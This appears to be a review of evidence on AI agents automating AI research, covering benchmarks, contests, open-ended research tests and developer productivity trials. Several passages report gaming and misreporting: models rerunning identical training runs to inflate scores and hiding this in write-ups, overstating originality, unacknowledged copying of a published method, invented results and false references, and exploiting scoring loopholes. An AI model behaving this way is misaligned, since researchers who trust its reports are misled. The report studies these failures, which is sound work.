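| Grading | Hidden tests; right or wrong, with part marks at the IOI | A score relative to the best rival | Experiment results and colleagues' judgement |
| Codebase | None | None | Large, shared and often badly documented |
| Cost of a wrong answer | A rejected submission and lost time | A lower score and a five-minute wait | Wasted computing, or a false result that nobody notices |

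The last row is probably the most important for AI laboratories. Contestants learn immediately when a program fails, but a bug in evaluation code can produce a believable number that researchers may spend weeks building on.

The heuristic contest comes closest to research work because it has no known best answer. A contestant thinks of an idea, writes it, runs it on sample cases, and keeps it if the average score improves. Engineers speeding up a model's training code work in much the same loop. They also have to decide when to stop refining one approach and try another, which takes a little research taste. The final scoring uses new inputs, so a program that does well only on the cases its author saw will score poorly, much as a model that has fitted its test set does poorly on a new dataset.

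Experiments in the heuristic contest require little computation. Programs in the 2025 final had two seconds per case, so a contestant could test a change on 50 cases in under two minutes on a single processor. At an AI lab, testing a new training method can occupy many chips for days.

In December 2025, ALE-Agent, built by the Japanese company Sakana AI, beat all 804 human participants in a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest. The agent made 2,654 calls to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 20 a minute, for a total of roughly $1,300, which shows how much low-cost trials can help. The problem was to plan investments in machines that make apples and in machines that make those machines. The agent's winning method gave value to machines that were not yet running, and it could rebuild large parts of a plan at once, where most programs would change one step at a time. Sakana and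 AtCoder have also turned 40 past heuristic problems into a benchmark, *ALE-Bench*.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it. After reading the logs, he was impressed by the agent's method but thought that people still reasoned more accurately and that the agent had won because it tried so many things. Its record over many contests was weaker, equivalent to 66th place among active competitors. If Nochide is right, the advantage should shrink when each trial costs thousands of dollars and a lab can afford only a few.

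AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* restricted the automatic generation and selection of many programs in its heuristic contests, because computing power would otherwise largely decide the results. AtCoder later found that ordinary chat services had begun to generate and select programs this way without users asking. Since August 2026, *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) has barred conversational AI from short heuristic contests, though contestants may still use code completion.

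Another Japanese contest, ISUCON, is closer to engineering in one respect, because teams have eight hours to speed up an existing web service. In 2026 the service was a photo-sharing network running on five servers, with users in three regions and delays between them. whywaita (2026) explains in *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* that the organisers put no limits on AI and gave the service many more parts than usual, because they trusted teams with coding agents to cope.

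## Tests of AI research tasks that have a fixed score

Several benchmarks score agents automatically, as programming contests do, but use tasks from AI research instead of puzzles. The agent gets a machine-learning task, some data and a limited amount of time or computing power, and a program scores the result. Many of these benchmarks also record how people did on the same task. The tasks rarely have a perfect answer, so the agent works by trial and error, as contestants did in AtCoder's heuristic final.

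These tasks are more like research engineering than contest problems are. An experiment may take hours on a GPU, a chip used to train AI models, and the agent has to decide how to use a fixed budget. But someone else has already chosen the problem and the measure of success.

### Competitions and published papers

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) collects 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given dataset. In one of the smallest, the agent receives comments labelled as insulting or not and has to train a model that spots insults in new comments. The agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the original leaderboard. In a competition this small, bronze goes to the top 40 percent, here the top 20 of 50 teams. The standard set-up allows 24 hours and one modest GPU.

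In October 2024 the best agent won medals in 16.9 percent of the competitions in OpenAI's *MLE-bench*. By February 2026 the top entry on the leaderboard had reached 77.8 percent with a combination of four models, but its developers acknowledged that it used leaked answers. For example, the data for a competition on predicting which requests for free pizza succeed includes the name of whoever gave the pizza. The best entries without declared leaks reached 61.3 percent. OpenAI lists leaks in four competitions, worth about 5 points, so they probably explain only part of the 16.5-point difference. *ScienceFlow* (2026) describes a newer agent that reached 70.2 percent.

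Medals are a crude measure of progress. In *MLE-World* (2026), agents attempted 17 of the competitions and won no medals in nine. In another competition, average results ranged from beating 3 percent of human entries to beating 54 percent, yet only one submission earned a medal. The comparison with humans is also imprecise. Kaggle does not release its hidden test data, so MLE-bench scores agents on a new split of the training data. Some of the competitions date from 2013, and agents can use better methods developed in the decade since.

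Success in these competitions did not carry over to every field, at least with 2025 models. *ReX-MLE* (2025) tested agents using GPT-5 on medical-imaging contests. In two of them, nearly all the agents stayed at the very bottom of the human ranking, even when given three days instead of one.

*PaperBench* (2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference without the original code. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues worked with the papers' authors to divide the replications into 8,316 separately graded parts, so an agent can earn credit for implementing a method correctly even if its final experiment fails. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent in April 2025, and machine-learning PhDs did better on the subset they tried. That model is now several generations old, so its score is mainly of historical interest.

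*CORE-Bench* (2024) has 270 easier tasks, based on 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The agent gets each paper's code and data and only has to rerun them and report the right results. The benchmark's first specialised agent scored 60 percent on the easiest level. The hardest level leaves out the instructions for installing and running the software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from about 20 percent on that level in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

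Not all of that rise came from better models. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-5 solved 26.7 percent of the hardest tasks with the benchmark's own agent program. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in OpenAI's Codex on a corrected set of tasks, and it scored 84.6 percent. They found 15 errors in the original 45 tasks, such as wrong answers in the answer key, and 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as results the agent could read from an existing file. The agent program mattered even on the corrected tasks, where GPT-5.4 scored 94.9 percent in Codex and 51.3 percent in the benchmark's own program.

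The best agent now scores 100 percent on the corrected set, and the next four tie at 97.4 percent. Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, in which people reproduced results about twice as fast with an agent as without one. That probably understates the benefit, because a fifth of the unaided attempts ran out of time. Across repeated runs, agents were right 93 percent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 percent. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so without an answer key a researcher would still have to check all of an agent's work.

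### Short budgets and long ones

One of Lifland and Jurkovic's forecasts started from the saturation of RE-Bench. On that benchmark, agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR (2026) notes that PaperBench later showed the same pattern, and explains it with a model based on picking apples. An agent quickly finds the easy improvements, such as better settings for a training run, and then runs out of ideas it can reach. A second run mostly finds the same improvements. People start more slowly but can find harder ones, so their results keep getting better as the budget grows.

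METR tested coding agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in 2024 to 85.56 seconds by March 2026, and METR's agents started from there. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each further 1 percent reduction takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. It spent up to $10,000 per agent over five days, including GPUs.

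Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5 percent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. METR summarises an agent's ability as its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve equal gains. This was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. With a larger budget, a person would achieve more than the agent, and at METR's estimated rate would have gained about 4 percent for $10,000. That rate is very uncertain. The horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if a person needed only $1,000 for each 1 percent gain, and rise to $14,400 if a person needed $10,000 for each 1 percent.

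There are signs that the pattern is weakening as models improve. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight new AI research problems, with 40 hours on one GPU for each attempt. The models and the experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent implemented every experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn compare them using a compute multiplier:

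multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU-hours the model needs to reach it

If the model takes 20 hours to reach the score an expert finished with after 40, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Newer models also make better use of the later hours. After the first 30 GPU-hours, 43 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved their result, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's.

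Opus 4.8, the best performer on NanoGPT in METR's tests, had a multiplier of 0.84 here, close to the experts. The most likely reason it did so much worse on NanoGPT is that two years of public competition had already found the easy improvements, whereas nobody had worked on the new problems before. AI labs have problems of both kinds, but the code they use for their largest training runs is probably more like NanoGPT.

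*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks such as aircraft design, gives further evidence on how agents use long time budgets. Some agents on RE-Bench did best when they split their time into many 30-minute attempts. On OWE-Bench, two shorter runs did not beat one longer run on any task, which suggests that current agents can build on their own earlier work. But they don't always use all the time they have. One of Anthropic's Opus models scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design when told it had eight hours instead of four, although most of its eight-hour runs finished within four.

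### Automatic experiment loops

An agent that can propose a change, test it and read the score can repeat the process all night. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, a well-known example, the agent edits a training program, runs a short experiment, keeps the edit only if the result improves, then starts again. METR (2026) cites speed-ups that autoresearch found in nanochat, Karpathy's small program for building a chatbot, as one sign that agents can contribute to AI research on their own.

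Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which the company let Codex and Claude Code work for two weeks on a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents could change only the optimiser (the rule that updates the model as it learns), some settings and the starting values. They made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 GPU-hours, and cut the number of steps by 2 percent, from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. Few human researchers would have the patience to make so many runs for such a small gain, but it makes sense for a company with idle chips.

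In a later comparison, Prime Intellect started agents from a baseline of 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Fewer steps are better.

| Model | After 24 hours | Best result | Time to best result | Gap to human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 53.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 52.2% |
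| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 35.9% |

Fable 5 made about half of its progress after the first day, so it kept finding easy improvements well beyond the budgets in older tests. It still did not reach the human record.

Agents in loops like these can easily mistake luck for progress. Training varies randomly, so two runs of the same program give slightly different results. An agent that tries hundreds of small changes and keeps the best score will tend to keep whichever change got lucky. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to improve NanoGPT, but the gains disappeared when METR reran the models' final programs. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller gain from a single run. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

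Most of the changes were also fairly ordinary. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in METR's test, largely by adjusting the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70 percent of the ideas from the two best models were good enough to merge, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. He did like one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading training data, which the model found by measuring how long each part of a training step took.

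Jaffe and Sherburn looked for novelty more systematically by having a model compare 540 of the submitted solutions with the published literature. None contained a new component. The human experts did not invent anything either, so the tasks may not reward invention within 40 GPU-hours. A benchmark that rewards invention would probably need to allow much longer attempts.

### Anthropic's 52x speed-up

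Anthropic gives each model it releases the same program for training a small AI system and asks for a faster version. The correctness checks also stay the same, so Claude can only rewrite the code, run it, time it and try again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

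The 52x figure measures how much faster the program runs, not how much faster research goes. A training run that used to take 52 minutes would now take one minute, however long Claude spent writing the new version. The gain also depends on how slow the original program was. Anthropic notes this and warns against treating the number as a real-world training speed-up. People had already made the NanoGPT program more than 30 times as fast before METR's agents started, and Opus 4.8 then improved it by only another 1.5 percent. A lab whose training code is already efficient should expect gains closer to 1.5 percent.

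Speed-ups multiply, so it is more natural to compare them by counting doublings. The person's 4-fold speed-up is two doublings, and Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up is between five and six. The person would presumably also have achieved a larger speed-up with more time. The 13-fold ratio between the two results therefore doesn't show that Claude is 13 times as good as a person.

The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. Their results improved from 3x to 52x in eleven months on a real research engineering task, and 52x is far beyond what a skilled person achieves in a working day. Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at this part of research, where someone has already defined the experiment and the agent only has to optimise it.

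### Choosing the goal and the score

Agents do best in these tests when someone else has set a goal and written a score they can check as they work. But a score rarely captures everything a researcher wants, so an agent may improve the score without achieving the goal. In METR's NanoGPT test, one of Opus 4.8's gains came from stopping training the moment the program hit the target quality, a change the maintainer rejected as too brittle.

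Anthropic's best-known research result shows both the strength and the limits of this kind of work. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score measures how much of a performance gap the researchers close:

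gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If these were 60 and 80 percent, a result of 70 percent would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. This is the best evidence here that agents can handle the Design phase of a project when the goal is clear.

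People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, though, and the method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production-scale models, possibly because the agents had found ideas that suited the particular models and data in the test. Two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, so the comparison is better evidence of what $18,000 of agent time can achieve than of how good each agent's ideas were.

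Newer tests have agents improve a whole AI model, which makes the gap between score and goal easier to see. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours to train a model, and people then rated the results. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 trained a model that scored 66.7 on a mathematics contest, compared with 21.7 for the reference model. But people preferred the model that Gemini 3.8 Flash trained using only 19 GPU-hours. In *RSIGym* (2026), Claude Opus 5 achieved 97 percent of the available improvement on a mathematics contest but only 18 percent on Terminal-Bench, the test of command-line work. An agent that can raise one benchmark score may therefore be much less able to build a generally useful model.

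Jaffe and Sherburn altered four tasks so that the models knew a hidden score existed but not how it worked, and lost access to the data for checking their progress. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts still had the score, so the lower figures understate how the models would do against people facing the same uncertainty.

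Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. This is a better approach and closer to what a researcher at a lab has to do.

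## Tests of open-ended research projects

Jaffe and Sherburn tested models' experimental judgement on problems where an expert could be expected to make progress. Researchers at an AI lab often don't know whether progress is likely. They have to find an idea, decide what evidence would support it, and recognise when to give up on it. In 2026 several groups tested these skills by giving agents a broad goal and judging the finished research. Agents did much worse than on tasks with a fixed score, although the tests are small and few include the newest models.

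### Rediscovering a published training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval measures whether an agent can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that people recently published. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report its first results. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Post-training is the stage when developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text.

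Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye express each agent's gain over the existing method as a share of SDPO's gain.

Sol's best result was 15 percent when comparing scores after similar training times and leaving out gains outside the scope of the task. On a generous reading it was 35 percent, but Sol's method made training much slower. Sol also seems to have copied its method from earlier techniques it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

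Both models nevertheless reported more success than they had achieved. They repeated almost identical training runs, which made a lucky score more likely. On average, the best of ten identical runs scores about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical one. The transcripts show that both models knew the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

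The write-ups also overstated how original the methods were. Owen and Bye could not tell whether the models were deliberately cheating, confused or just incoherent. Whatever the cause, a lab would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

The training data of newer models probably included the SDPO paper, which contains the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

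InnovationEval has used only one target paper so far, and the figure could be quite different for another. SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a human project that worked. Many human teams with the same starting point and budget would presumably find nothing worth publishing, but Epoch AI has no figure for how often that happens. Each target is useful only for a short time, because later models will have the paper in their training data.

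### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and web access to write its own paper. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

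One question was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data makes the model less accurate, but not when the data changes in harmless ways.

The agents did nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed problems with their equipment, including four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because of a missing system directory. People patched one bug in the agent software, added a day to the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. Before the test, nine of 11 surveyed collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

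The authors rejected both papers. They gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 and the personality paper 2.

The TabPFN agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions, but it closely resembled published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60 on real data.

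David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, objected to how the agent chose and measured traits. It picked five by hand, such as cheerful and verbose, and trained models on text typical of each. It then measured success mainly by counting words associated with the trait, so a model that had learned only the vocabulary would score well. He also could not see what the method was for, since it did no better than an existing technique under a fair comparison.

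Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents responded poorly when those hypotheses failed small tests. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent dropped all six of its approaches within 14 hours and then spent more than 100 hours on a paper about why the task couldn't be done. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

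The agents also had AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the points the authors later made. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

To check whether the fault lay with one model or its software, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Sol did better at finding a dataset with real changes in it, but its experiments were again too small to support a conclusion. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing.

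Sol was also more honest here than in InnovationEval. It registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by the Opus 4.8 agents either. Perhaps models are more cautious when writing a paper for sceptical reviewers than when trying to reach a numerical target, which may encourage them to inflate the number. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance.

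This study covers only two questions. The reviewers had already settled on their own approaches, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the study's lead researchers are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. They disclose this and have published the reviews so that readers can judge for themselves. The low scores are hard to attribute to bias alone, because the reviewers objected to specific errors. But the papers were written by models older than Opus 5.5, which did better than the experts in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests.

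### A paper that passed peer review

Other projects have sent AI-written papers to reviewers who did not know which papers an AI had written. The best-known system is The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI and academic partners, which proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how three of its papers were submitted to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to this and told reviewers that the 43 submissions included some AI-written papers.

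One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The other two scored too low to be accepted. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the first paper, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned to do with all three. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), the paper was about obstacles to improving how well neural networks generalise. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had not worked.

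The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent for the main conference. At that workshop rate, at least one of three typical submissions would get in 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.3³), and on average about two would. One success in three therefore shows only that the system can produce an acceptable workshop paper. People picked the most promising outputs at every stage, though they did not edit the papers. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

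Another system, Zochi, has met a higher standard. Its developer, Intology, reported that the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a Zochi paper in 2025. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

Peer review shows that a few researchers found a paper clear, plausible and interesting enough to accept, but not that its numbers are right, since reviewers do not rerun the experiments and NeurIPS does not expect them to check every line. Reviewers' decisions are also inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Acceptance is even weaker evidence if a developer can produce papers cheaply, submit many of them and announce only the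 successes.

### Checking the code behind the paper

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a reader can miss by seeing only the finished manuscript. Their system, ResearchArena, gave three coding agents 13 computer science topics and little further guidance. Each agent worked on each topic three times, choosing its own question, running experiments and writing a paper. This produced 117 papers for about $9 each.

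An automated reviewer first scored the manuscripts on a ten-point scale, without access to the code or logs. Three AI agents then reviewed them with access to both, and finally the researchers inspected every paper by hand.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
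| Papers that did not match their code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers looked about as good as the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which scored 5.42. Judged with the code and logs as well, almost all of them fell below the acceptance threshold, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 met the standard of a top conference. Some papers contained invented results, and others listed baseline methods that the agent had never run. Codex was much more reliable, but it often called its work a pilot study and tested very little.

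The manuscript-only reviewer did not distinguish well between stronger and weaker papers. On average, it scored ICLR papers that people accepted only 0.25 points higher than those they rejected, while human reviewers scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher.

Other automated reviewers have different faults. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) found that the original AI Scientist's built-in reviewer rejected all seven of the system's own papers, but also nine of ten human papers, including four that conferences had accepted. *ScientistOne* (2026) compares several systems using another automated reviewer. The reviewer accepted none of 15 papers by the later version of The AI Scientist and six of 15 by ScientistOne, a newer system that checks its claims against its data. Such scores may be useful for comparing systems, but they are weak evidence that any paper would satisfy an expert.

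Codex's average score fell slightly when Zhang and colleagues reran eight of the topics on eight faster GPUs instead of one. This fits with the unspent budgets in the NeurIPS experiment and suggests that the agents were short of good experimental plans.

### Few of the ideas are new

Agents rarely produce new ideas even when they get good results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) analyses 252 of agents' best solutions to AI research tasks. The largest group, 44 percent, added several established techniques to a standard approach. After a manual review, only three solutions counted as novel, and 16 exploited loopholes in the scoring.

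The problem remains when agents choose their own question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop quality, but low on novelty and generality. People still had some influence, because changing the one or two sentences that set the research area changed the kind of research the agent did.

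Comparing agents' ideas with what human researchers do next gives a much larger sample. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals, which agents wrote using the literature up to the end of 2025, with 2026 papers from the same fields. It covers four fields, including code generation and machine-learning systems. The agents fell well short of the human researchers, but they were better at finding the general directions a field would take than at proposing the specific approaches. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) uses 152 ICLR oral papers. Agents with comparable background information often failed to reach the same key decisions as the human researchers.

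Both comparisons treat the human choice as the right answer. An agent's proposal could be good even if nobody pursued it, and researchers sometimes choose what is fashionable. The results are therefore stronger evidence that agents choose differently from people than that they choose badly.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Much of a researcher's judgement goes into small decisions, such as which possible cause of a failure to check first. Anthropic tested these decisions using its own researchers' Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, which involved open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered.

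Claude models saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the idea from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. In April 2026, it preferred Mythos Preview's idea 64 percent of the time.

These results do not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The test included only moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, which made that choice easier to beat. If two researchers were equally good and a test included only moments when the first went wrong, the second would usually do better.

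Anthropic acknowledges this, and also tried 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If *d* is the share of all decisions that are detours, and every other decision is like these strong ones, then Mythos Preview's overall win rate would be roughly

win rate = 0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

This is above 50 percent only if *d* is more than about 0.68, which means the researchers would have to be going off course in over two-thirds of their decisions. The estimate is crude because the 20 percent figure covers several models and many decisions are probably neither detours nor especially strong.

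The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, since both models faced the same kind of handicapped opponent. With 129 moments, each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The judge also saw the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to guess the outcome of the model's suggestion. Even a perfect score would only measure how well a model chooses the next step in a problem that a person had already decided to work on.

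### Separating judgement from execution

When an agent fails at a whole project, the cause could be a poor idea, faulty code or a misreading of the results. Some tests make it easier than others to identify the cause.

| Test | What the agent decides | How the work is judged | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | How to get existing code running | Answer key | Execution only |
| InnovationEval | The method and experiments | Gain compared with a human paper | Both together |
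| NeurIPS questions | Hypotheses, evidence, when to start over | The original authors' reviews | Both, with logs that help to separate them |
| ResearchArena | Almost everything within a topic | Automated reviews and checks of the code | Both, especially whether the experiments support the paper |
| The AI Scientist | Almost everything within a workshop's theme | Blind peer review | How convincing the finished paper is |
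| TasteVal | Experiments and what to conclude from them | Hidden score, compared with experts | Judgement within a given problem |
| Next-step test | One step in a session | A model that knows the outcome | Judgement about a single decision |

The two whole-project tests seem to support different conclusions about execution. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, because models failed even when they knew about SDPO. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents could do the engineering. But getting a known method to work also requires diagnosis, because the first version often performs badly and the researcher has to work out whether the method or the implementation is at fault. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after several bad results, and the NeurIPS agents similarly dropped their best hypotheses after small tests. Both cases look like poor judgement during execution,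 which a test of judgement or execution alone could miss.

Models do much better when they get quick, clear feedback. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to check. They found that the best models' compute multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores relative to the experts did not accelerate in the same way, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period. So the recent gains are mainly in how quickly models match an expert's result, while how far they surpass it has grown much more slowly.

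Rerunning the NeurIPS questions with newer models would help show whether the difference comes from the models or the kind of task. But the personality paper is now public, so a newer model might have memorized it, as happened with SDPO. *Into the Unknown* (2026) is a larger set of 15 open problems, built from follow-up projects that scientists proposed to their own papers. The scientists set the success criteria, and an AI agent grades submissions against them. This makes it cheaper to test many models, but the results will depend on how well the grader can judge research.

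## Studies of developers at work with coding agents

To estimate labour uplift, researchers have to compare similar work done with and without AI, because tests of agents working alone do not measure how much faster a person works with one. Studies in 2025 and 2026 tried this with open-source volunteers, the staff of a software company and more than 100,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub. The results range from a 19 percent slowdown to a 180 percent increase in coding activity. Much of the spread comes from differences in the tools, the projects and what each study measured.

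### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with AI tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. The tasks were mostly bug fixes and new features and took two hours on average. For each task, the developer first estimated how long it would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and agent, and ran Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in it.

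Because the developers described each task before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or by splitting one job into several. The outcome was simply time:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks done with AI took 34 percent longer on average. Those tasks were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and after adjusting for this Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made the work take 19 percent longer. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and after the study they still thought it had saved 20 percent. Outside experts in economics predicted a saving of 39 percent, and those in machine learning predicted 38 percent.

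The developers misjudged the effect of AI but otherwise judged their work quite well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

Screen recordings show that with AI the developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects well, having worked on them for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to codebases of about 1.1 million lines. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of those projects, but the sample was too small to test any one cause properly.

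The models in this trial are several generations old, and many developers have since moved from asking for suggestions to handing whole tasks to agents. Even in 2025, METR had early evidence that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix on some of these projects, though it left out tests or documentation. The 19 percent figure is therefore of little use for estimating how much AI speeds up developers today. The gap between developers' estimates and the measured result is still relevant because companies still rely on surveys.

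### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, whose projects included smaller and less mature codebases, worked on more than 800 tasks in total. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Developers | Tools from | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February–June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
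| 10 of them, in the second trial | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

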